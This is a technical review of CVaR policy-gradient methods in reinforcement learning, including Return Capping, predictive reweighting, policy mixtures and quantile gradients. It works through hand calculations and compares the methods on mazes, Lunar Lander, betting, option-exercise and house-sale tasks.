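| None | 3.6 | 2 | −32 |

With a cap of −32, an agent that stays away in a fraction w of episodes and takes the long path in the rest has a capped mean of −32 for every w, so it is stuck at the barrier. With a cap of −20, its capped mean is −20 − 12w. The gradient is the same size whether w is 90% or 10%, and it comes from the episodes that GCVaR discards. A minimum cap of −20 therefore removes the barrier.

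The cap of 2 equals q_opt, but the long path has the highest capped mean for any cap between −32 and about 8.

A fixed cap also avoids the problem soft risk had at the fork, where a policy that mostly took the short path kept shifting towards that path. The capped mean of a mixed policy is the average of its strategies' capped means, weighted by how often the agent uses each. At a cap of −20 or 2, the gradient therefore favours the long path however rarely the agent takes it.

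When all three strategies are available, the first gradient steps can still move the policy in the wrong direction. The next table gives the gradient of the capped mean for each logit of the earlier softmax policy, which has a 70% chance of taking the short path, 10% of taking the long path and 20% of staying away.

| Cap | Short path | Long path | Staying away |
|---|---|---|---|
| −32 | −0.36 | +0.12 | +0.24 |
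| −30 | −0.11 | +0.17 | −0.06 |
| −20 | +1.15 | +0.42 | −1.57 |
| 2 | +3.71 | +1.03 | −4.74 |

The current 5% quantile is −32, so the first row is GCVaR's gradient multiplied by 0.05. With a cap of −30, just above the return from staying away, only the long path's logit rises. With a cap of 2, the theoretically correct value, the short path's logit rises almost four times as fast as the long path's, because the short path is much better than staying away and the agent already takes it often. In this small problem the agent would eventually come to prefer the long path, but in the full maze it could stop trying that path first.

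### Betting and driving

Mead and colleagues compared Return Capping with ordinary PPO, GCVaR and CVaR-PPO, which applies PPO only to the worst episodes. They measured CVaR against total environment steps. The methods that discard episodes can either update on fewer episodes or collect larger batches and update less often, and the researchers used whichever worked better.

In the betting game, the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. It can bet any multiple of one eighth of its tokens. Betting everything each time gives the highest mean, but the agent loses all its tokens in 74% of games. With α = 20%, GCVaR learned to bet almost nothing and got a CVaR close to zero. This is too cautious, since betting one eighth every time gives a CVaR of about +1.2 tokens. Return Capping did better than GCVaR and CVaR-PPO with all three minimum caps tested,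 and did best when the minimum cap was q_opt, which is 16.

One of the three minimum caps was 0, the return from betting nothing. At that cap, a winning bet earns no more than not betting, so the agent has no reason to bet until the cap rises. The cap can rise if the agent tries small bets early on. Betting one eighth every time, for example, gives a 20% quantile of about +3.6.

In the driving task, an agent travels through a network of roads and receives a reward of 80 for reaching the destination, with α = 5%. It loses 1, 2 or 18 points for crossing a highway segment and 7 or 8 for a small lane. In most runs, CVaR-PPO performed about as well as Return Capping, and GCVaR took much longer. In two of the eight CVaR-PPO runs, the agent never learned to reach the destination. Mead and colleagues left these two runs out of the main comparison, which makes CVaR-PPO look better, and included them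 in an appendix, where its average is much worse. The minimum cap made little difference in this task.

### The two mazes

The continuous maze is the Guarded Maze without its limit of 32 step penalties. An agent that stays away from the goal now loses a point per step for up to 161 steps, which is far worse than the short path's CVaR of about −54. Mead and colleagues argue that the original rule made it easier to avoid settling on the short path, because even random exploration had a better CVaR than that path. Removing the limit makes the agent more likely to settle on the short path, but it doesn't remove the tail barrier, since all episodes that reach neither the guard nor the goal still have the same return.

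The table shows where the six runs of each method ended, with α = 5%.

| Method | Path around the guard | Short path | Goal not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return Capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| GCVaR | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Six runs per method is a small sample. If Return Capping and CVaR-PPO were equally reliable and eight of their 12 runs succeeded, those eight would include all six Return Capping runs about 3% of the time.

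The discrete maze has a short path of 6 steps and a safe path of 14, the same lengths as in the hand calculations. In an earlier version by Luo and colleagues, the paths were 9 and 11 steps, so the safe path added 2 steps instead of 8. With α = 20%, CVaR-PPO reliably found the safe path, but Return Capping needed about half as many environment steps to find it.

In both mazes, the result depended strongly on the minimum cap. High minimum caps led to the short path, including a minimum equal to q_opt, for which the proof guarantees that the best policy is the right one. Mead and colleagues suggest that a high cap draws the agent to the simpler short path before it discovers the long one, while a low cap makes it indifferent to path length at first.

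A hand calculation supports this. Early in training, the agent takes longer routes than necessary. Suppose it needs 20 steps for the detour and 10 for the route past the guard. With a cap of 2, the capped mean is −4 for the detour and −3.6 for the guarded route, so the agent prefers the guarded route. With a cap of −20, the means are −20 and −22.8, so it prefers the detour. At this lower cap, the extra steps no longer affect the mean, but the largest payments still do.

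In the continuous maze, the lowest minimum cap was −151, ten points above the return from staying away. An agent that stays away falls below the cap only in its last ten steps. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces this 10-point penalty to about 2 points at the start of the episode. This weakens the incentive that the minimum cap is meant to provide, though the incentive was still strong enough in these runs.

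None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the cap. GCVaR has no critic, and CVaR-PPO's critic biases its gradient. A fairer test would give PPO the same capped rewards but always set the cap to the current quantile. The sensitivity to the minimum cap is better evidence that the cap matters, because those runs differ only in the minimum cap.

### Lunar Lander

In Lunar Lander, the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. Mead and colleagues added a random reward for landing on the right, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 100. In the worst 20% of cases this reward averages −70, so a risk-averse agent with α = 20% should land on the left.

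The do-nothing policy has a CVaR of about −128 here, and a minimum cap based on it didn't reliably lead to the best policy. The researchers instead set the minimum cap to 200, the CVaR of the risk-neutral policy. Learning that policy takes 400,000 steps, compared with 1.5 million for the main training run, and they also plotted the results with these extra steps included.

With this cap, Return Capping learned to land on the left without being overly cautious. CVaR-PPO also landed on the left but stayed very conservative and stopped improving. GCVaR never learned to land. A method that mixes a risk-neutral and a risk-averse policy learned the risk-neutral behaviour.

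A high minimum cap helps when the agent must first learn a difficult skill that both risk-neutral and safe policies need, such as landing in Lunar Lander. It hurts when the risk-neutral solution is easier to find than the safe one, as in the mazes. The designer may not know in advance which case applies.

Luo and Delage tested Return Capping independently, on the same three tasks as GCVaR, and found weaker results. In their maze, the method quickly earned high returns but didn't always take the safe path. In their Lunar Lander, where the random reward has a mean of zero, it landed on the left less reliably than their own method. When balancing a pole, it didn't consistently avoid the region with noisy rewards. They set the cap to an estimate of q_opt, 0 in the maze and 270 in Lunar Lander. The maze result therefore agrees with Mead and colleagues' finding that a cap near q_opt can favour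 the short path, but it is weaker evidence of how the method would do with a low minimum cap.

### Weighting rewards by the chance of a bad ending

Kim and Min's predictive CVaR policy gradient also changes the reward at each step. It multiplies each reward by the predicted probability that the episode will end in the tail, instead of capping the total.

The learner updates three things after each episode or batch:

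- **The quantile.** Its estimate rises by a small amount proportional to α if the return is above it, and falls by an amount proportional to 1 − α otherwise. It settles where a fraction α of returns are below it.
- **The predictor.** A regression learns whether an episode will end in the tail. Its inputs are the current state and the gap between the reward so far and the quantile, so one predictor works for any threshold.
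- **The policy.** An ordinary policy gradient uses the weighted rewards, and each action receives credit only for the rewards that follow it.

Replacing a yes-or-no outcome with its predicted probability can't increase the variance of a single weighted reward if the prediction is exact. Kim and Min don't prove the same for the whole gradient, because the weighted rewards at different steps are related.

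The weighting can also introduce bias, because it leaves out how the policy changes the chance of entering the tail. In the fork at p = 1/2, with exact predictions, the weighted rewards give a gradient of −22 instead of −16, the same error as subtracting zero instead of q. Kim and Min include a correction term with an adjustable multiplier, which would have to equal the quantile to remove the bias in the fork. Return Capping doesn't need the correction, because a capped return already measures the distance from the cap.

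Kim and Min first tested the method on a version of blackjack. The agent repeatedly draws a random number between 0 and 4 and adds it to its score, but receives a penalty of about 30 if the total exceeds 21. The policy has one parameter, the total at which it tends to stop. The best value is about 14.2 for CVaR at α = 10% and between 16 and 17 for the mean. The table gives the variance of the gradient estimate.

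| Policy | Predictive method | Same method without predictions | GCVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the mean | 33.7 | 97.6 | 96.9 |
| Best for CVaR | 6.7 | 24.0 | 24.7 |

The predictions reduced the variance by a factor of about three to four, and the method reached the CVaR-optimal threshold faster than the other two. The correction used a multiplier of only 0.3, although the quantile was about 11 at the risk-neutral starting point. The calculation for the fork suggests a noticeable bias here, so it is unclear why the method still settled at the right threshold.

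The second experiment used 990 days of prices for two stocks. The agent traded the difference between them every ten minutes and adjusted its strategy every other day. The predictive method earned the highest cumulative return of the four methods tested. This is limited evidence about tail risk because the objective was the mean return plus only a tenth of the 20% CVaR, and the reported result was total profit.

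The method did poorly in Luo and Delage's tests. In the maze it earned some reward at first and then failed, and in Lunar Lander it never learned a reasonable policy. It earned high returns when balancing the pole but didn't reliably avoid the noisy region. Luo and Delage suspect that the probability of a bad ending is hard for a neural network to learn from the reward earned so far. The missing correction can't explain the maze result, because they fixed the quantile at 0 there, which makes the correction zero.

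Kim and Min's *Predictive CVaR Q-learning* learns the expected tail return and the probability of ending in the tail separately. The agent chooses the action that maximises the expected tail return minus the threshold times the tail probability, which supplies the missing correction. It also tries different thresholds during training, so it sometimes acts more boldly. In a small decision problem at α = 10%, this achieved a CVaR of 2.45, compared with 1.96 for the risk-neutral policy and a best possible 2.50. In a grid with obstacles, it achieved −55.8, compared with −58.4 for the risk-neutral policy and a best possible −53.3. The grid agent needed risk-neutral data at the start of training. Without it, the agent got stuck in poor behaviour even when it varied the threshold.

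## Adding a second source of learning signal

Return Capping replaces the returns that the learner optimises. Two other methods keep GCVaR's gradient. One adds a policy that learns from all stored episodes, and the other adds a gradient based on quantiles.

### A mixture of two policies

Luo and colleagues start from the observation that many risky tasks require caution only in some states. On an empty road, for example, a cautious driver and one who maximises the average reward do the same thing. Their method therefore combines two policies:

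π(a | s) = w(s) π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ(a | s)

Here πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one, and the mixing weight w(s) is the probability of using π′ in state s. The agent makes this choice afresh at every step. Training works as follows:

1. Run a batch of episodes with the mixture and add them to a store of past episodes.
2. Update π′ and w with GCVaR.
3. Once every 30 to 50 batches, update πⁿ with data from the store.

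The last step uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method that learns from stored data without running new episodes. IQL estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action and a value V(s) for each state. In Lunar Lander, an error counts four times as much when V is below Q as when it is above, which pulls V towards the values of the better stored actions. The policy πⁿ then imitates the stored actions, giving more weight to those with a high Q − V.

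Only πⁿ learns from all the data, because π′ and w still depend on the tail. In Lunar Lander, where each batch has 30 episodes and α = 10%, only two episodes per batch have nonzero weight.

### How the mixture lifts a flat tail

Suppose the agent must walk nine steps along a corridor within 100 steps and loses a point per step. Two of its four directions lead into walls, so if it picks a direction at random at each step, it needs 180 steps on average. About 64% of episodes run out of time and return exactly −100, and these identical returns form a tail barrier.

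If the agent takes the risk-neutral action, forward, half the time, it moves forward with probability 62.5% and back with probability 12.5%. It then arrives after about 18 steps and almost never runs out of time. This requires mixing the two policies at every step. If the agent instead chose one of them for a whole episode, 32% of episodes would still fail and the barrier would remain.

In the maze, the agent now regularly reaches the risky square, and its worst returns differ from one another, so the GCVaR gradient is no longer zero. Luo and colleagues confirmed this in their version of the maze, with α = 10% and 50 episodes per batch. When they gave the mixture a ready-made risk-neutral policy, the flat left end of the return quantiles disappeared. With plain GCVaR, the gradient was zero during most of training.

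GCVaR still has to learn where to depart from πⁿ. The score of an action with respect to w(s) is proportional to π′(a | s) − πⁿ(a | s), so the weight changes only in states where the two policies differ. Suppose that in the fork πⁿ always takes the short path, π′ takes each path half the time, and w is 1/2. The gradient of the 5% CVaR with respect to the logit of w is +5.3, which makes the agent use π′ more often. At w = 1% the gradient is only +0.16, so a mixture that starts too close to πⁿ learns slowly.

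In Luo and colleagues' maze, the safe path differs from the risk-neutral policy mainly in its first move. After training, w was high around the starting square and much lower further along.

### Lunar Lander and simulated robots

In the Lunar Lander experiment, the random reward for landing on the right averages zero. The mixture's average return over ten runs ended up close to that of an ordinary policy gradient, but the agent landed on the left more often. On its own, πⁿ had no preference for either side, so the preference for the safer left side came from π′ and w.

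The other tasks use MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots. In each one, entering a risky region adds noise to the reward at every step. All three experiments use α = 20% and ten runs.

| Task | Noise (standard deviation) | Episodes per batch | GCVaR | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 10 | 30 | Avoids the noise | Avoids the noise |
| Two-legged runner | 50 | 15 | Stays near the start | Runs away from the noise |
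| Four-legged walker | 50 | 15 | Stays near the start | Walks away from the noise |

The results for the two walking robots are hard to interpret. Luo and Delage later left these tasks out of their own tests because an agent can earn a high return by wandering near the start. GCVaR's agents may therefore have done better than their final positions suggest.

Luo and colleagues also compared the mixture with CeSoR in the driving game, with α = 5% and 80 episodes per batch. The mixture had a higher mean and CVaR than GCVaR, but CeSoR did slightly better than both and learned fastest. Adding soft risk to the mixture sped up early learning without changing the final mean. With the sampler added as well, the mixture only matched CeSoR, so it seems most useful when the designer can't control the environment.

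### When caution and average reward conflict

The mixture relies on the assumption that the cautious action is also the best on average in most states. The experiments barely test this. In Lunar Lander and the MuJoCo tasks, the added noise averages zero, so avoiding it doesn't lower the average return, and in the maze the safe path is only two steps longer. When Mead and colleagues gave the risky landing a positive mean, the mixture learned the risk-neutral behaviour. The assumption would fail completely in their betting game, where the risk-neutral agent bets everything in every round and a cautious agent should never do so.

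Even if the two policies should choose the same actions in most states, πⁿ must have learned to act well in the states that a cautious agent visits. Luo and colleagues tested this in Lunar Lander by training a risk-neutral policy for 3,000 episodes and then freezing it. The policy landed well by itself, but the mixture built on it didn't learn to land on the left reliably. They suggest that the frozen policy had visited too few states along the cautious route. Training πⁿ on the mixture's episodes reduces this problem.

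### Why a quantile can be learned step by step

Luo and Delage take their second signal from the definition of CVaR as the average of the quantiles below α. They maximise

(1 − ω) × CVaR + ω × E[q_u], with u drawn uniformly between 0 and α

where ω is a number between 0 and 1. Both terms are equal to the CVaR, so ω doesn't change the objective. The advantage is that the learner can estimate the second term's gradient in a different way, using all the data.

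Quantiles have a recursive structure. To keep the probability of falling short of a given return to at most u, an agent can divide this allowance among the possible next states. In the fork at p = 1/2, the 5% allowance becomes 10% on the short path and zero on the long path, which never fails. The 10% quantile of the short path is −12.2, which is also the 5% quantile of the mixed policy.

Dividing the allowance and choosing later actions are both maximisations, so the learner can do them in either order and optimise the later actions separately for each state and level. For CVaR, the corresponding division is a minimisation, because an adversary chooses which outcomes become more likely. The same recursion fails because a maximum and a minimum can't generally be swapped.

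Quantiles are also easy to learn from samples. The u-quantile is the y that minimises the average of a loss that equals u(x − y) when a sample x is above y and (1 − u)(y − x) when it is below. A learner can reduce this loss one sample at a time. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (Luo and Delage, 2026) points out that no such loss exists for CVaR alone. One does exist for the quantile and CVaR together.

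Muni and colleagues included the reward so far in the state, which let them learn static CVaR policies step by step for a robot crossing a grid of rough terrain. Their Q-learning converged after 50,000 iterations, and its results closely matched those of value iteration at most risk levels.

### The quantile gradient

The critic v(s, u) estimates the u-quantile of the future return from state s. The basic update is

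v(s, u) ← v(s, u) + η × (u − P[r + γ v(s′, ũ) < v(s, u)])

where η is a step size, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and ũ is uniform between 0 and 1. Drawing ũ at random has the same effect as drawing a possible future return from s′. The estimate rises if less than a fraction u of the outcomes fall below it, and it falls if more do.

The advantage of an action a is the same difference, calculated for that action:

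A(s, u, a) = u − P[r + γ v(s′, ũ) < v(s, u), given a]

An action's advantage is positive if the probability of a return below the current quantile, given that action, is less than u. In the fork at u = 5%, the quantile is −12.2, and 10% of short-path episodes fall below it. The short path's advantage is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, and the long path's is 0.05 − 0 = +0.05. Unlike GCVaR, this update directly reinforces the long-path episodes.

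One update of the full method has five steps:

1. Run N episodes, and draw a starting level u between 0 and α for each.
2. After every step, replace u with the lowest level at which v(s′, ·) is at least (v(s, u) − r)/γ. In the fork, u goes from 5% to 10% on the short path and drops to the lowest level if no guard appears.
3. Multiply each action's advantage by its score and average over the episodes. This gives the quantile gradient g₂. In practice the advantage combines estimates that look one, two or more steps ahead.
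4. Compute the GCVaR gradient g₁ from the same batch, and move θ in the direction (1 − ω) g₁ + ω g₂.
5. Train the critic at all levels on all the episodes.

### Whether the objective stays the same

The second term would change nothing if the gradients were exact. At a tail barrier, every quantile below α equals the same low return, so the term's gradient is zero too. The benefit must come from how the method estimates the gradient.

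One difference is that the update leaves out the density of returns at the quantile. In the fork at u = 5%, the update's expected value is −0.025, but the true gradient of the 5% quantile is −16. Their ratio is the density, 0.05/32. Leaving it out is harmless for a single level, but the density is lower deeper in the tail, so averaging over levels gives the worst outcomes too little weight. In a one-decision problem such as the fork, an episode's weight depends only on its rank within the tail. At α = 5%, a guard's payment of 80 points gets 84% of the weight of a payment of 800.

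The two gradients also differ in size. In the fork at α = 5%, g₁ is −16 and g₂ is about −0.01, so with ω = 0.5 the quantile term has little effect on the update while the GCVaR gradient g₁ is nonzero. When g₁ is zero, Adam rescales the small quantile gradient, which can then control the update. Luo and Delage rescaled the advantages in two of their three tasks, which changes the balance between the two terms.

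The critic may help at a barrier because its input in the maze is only the agent's position, without the time. An agent that never reaches the goal can lose almost 100 more points from a given square early in the episode, but only a few near the end. The critic's quantiles for that square therefore differ, even though every total return is the same, and the advantage can favour moves towards the goal.

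The quantile term is also approximate because the critic represents only ten quantile levels (5%, 15%, 25% and so on). At α = 20%, the term averages the quantiles at 5% and 15%, which gives −16.8 on the short path, while the true CVaR is −22. At α = 5%, it uses only the 5% quantile, which is −34.4, while the true CVaR is −66.4.

Finally, the policy depends only on the current state, although the best action for a given quantile usually also depends on the reward so far. Luo and Delage prove that if some optimal policy for the chosen quantile ignores the past and is unique, that policy maximises the expected advantage under its own quantile values. The learner starts with a different policy and different values, and it is not known whether its updates reach the optimum. The result also doesn't cover tasks in which ignoring the past makes the policy worse.

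Lowering ω to zero during training removes the quantile term's bias, so GCVaR's convergence theorem applies to the final phase. In Lunar Lander, ω stayed at 0.5 for the first 40% of training and then fell linearly to zero. In pole balancing, it dropped to zero after 25% of training. In the maze, it stayed at 0.5 throughout, so the theorem doesn't cover the final policy.

### The comparison on three tasks

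Luo and Delage compared five CVaR methods, using ten runs per method and 20 episodes per update. They report learning curves instead of tables of scores.

| Method | Maze, α = 10% | Lunar Lander, α = 20% | Balancing a pole, α = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile gradients | Quickly learns the safe path | High return, nearly always lands left | High return, avoids the noise |
| Return Capping | High return, safe path in some runs | High return, lands left less often | High return, often enters the noise |
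| Predictive reweighting | Fails | Fails | High return, often enters the noise |
| Mixture | Not tested | Slightly better than GCVaR | Faster than GCVaR, slower than the rest |
| GCVaR | Fails | Learns slowly | Learns slowly, avoids the noise |

Quantile gradients also had the highest 20% CVaR in Lunar Lander. The small batches put GCVaR and the mixture at a disadvantage, because at α = 20% only three episodes per update have nonzero GCVaR weights.

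The comparison omits CeSoR, which needs control over the environment, and a distributional method that had done poorly in the mixture experiments. It also omits CVaR-PPO, the strongest competitor in some of Mead and colleagues' tests. The only other value of ω that Luo and Delage tested is 0, which is GCVaR itself, so it is unclear how sensitive the method is to ω or its schedule.

### Later tests on options and house sales

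Jeong and Hong ran a larger comparison in November 2026, with ten runs for each version of their option-exercise task. The table gives the 20% CVaR for three of the 12 versions in which all assets are equally volatile. The last column counts the runs across all 12 in which the policy collapsed to exercising almost immediately. DIOS, their own method, works only for problems of this type.

| Method | 20 assets, price 110 | 50 assets, price 100 | 200 assets, price 110 | Collapsed runs out of 120 |
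|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIOS | 42.0 | 46.8 | 89.4 | 0 |
| Quantile gradients | 41.9 | 46.7 | 89.4 | 0 |
| Return Capping | 41.6 | 45.9 | 86.6 | 0 |
| GCVaR | 32.2 | 46.6 | 81.4 | 13 |
| Mixture | 25.8 | 46.6 | 81.3 | 16 |
| Predictive reweighting | 10.0 | 18.0 | 10.0 | At least 40 |

Quantile gradients were much more reliable than GCVaR, but training with them took three to four times as long. Return Capping had some advantage because Jeong and Hong took its minimum cap from policies already trained with DIOS.

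The mixture collapsed slightly more often than GCVaR. A likely reason is that GCVaR also trains the mixing weight w and can therefore switch πⁿ off. If w approaches 1 at the first decision and π′ exercises immediately, the risk-neutral policy never acts, and every episode has the same return.

Jeong and Hong tried Luo and Delage's three schedules for ω on one version and chose a constant 0.5. They also replaced the critic with the average return of the previous batch and lowered ω to zero late in training. With both changes, the CVaR for 20 assets and a starting price of 110 dropped from 41.9 to 33.1, not far above the 30.6 of a risk-neutral policy. The critic seems important, but the schedule change may explain part of the drop.

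At α = 10%, quantile gradients stayed within about 0.4 points of the best version of DIOS. At α = 5%, they fell behind by 2 to 19 points, although they still beat GCVaR in every version. With 20 episodes per batch, GCVaR contributes little or nothing at α = 5%. The critic's lowest level is also at the edge of the tail, which may explain the rest of the gap.

In a second task, an agent selling a house receives nine random offers one at a time, pays a fixed cost for each, and can accept only the current one. At α = 20%, quantile gradients had a higher CVaR than GCVaR in 14 of 24 versions, and the mixture had a higher CVaR than GCVaR in 10. Quantile gradients and GCVaR never differed by more than 0.7 points. Even the first offer is random, so accepting immediately doesn't create a tail barrier. This suggests that the large gains in the option task came mostly from avoiding collapse, not from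 using the data more efficiently.

Neither task tests the restriction to policies that ignore the past, because the agent receives its whole payoff when it stops. Jeong and Hong prove that in this case a policy can be optimal for CVaR using only the current state and time. Their comparison also leaves out CeSoR and CVaR-PPO.
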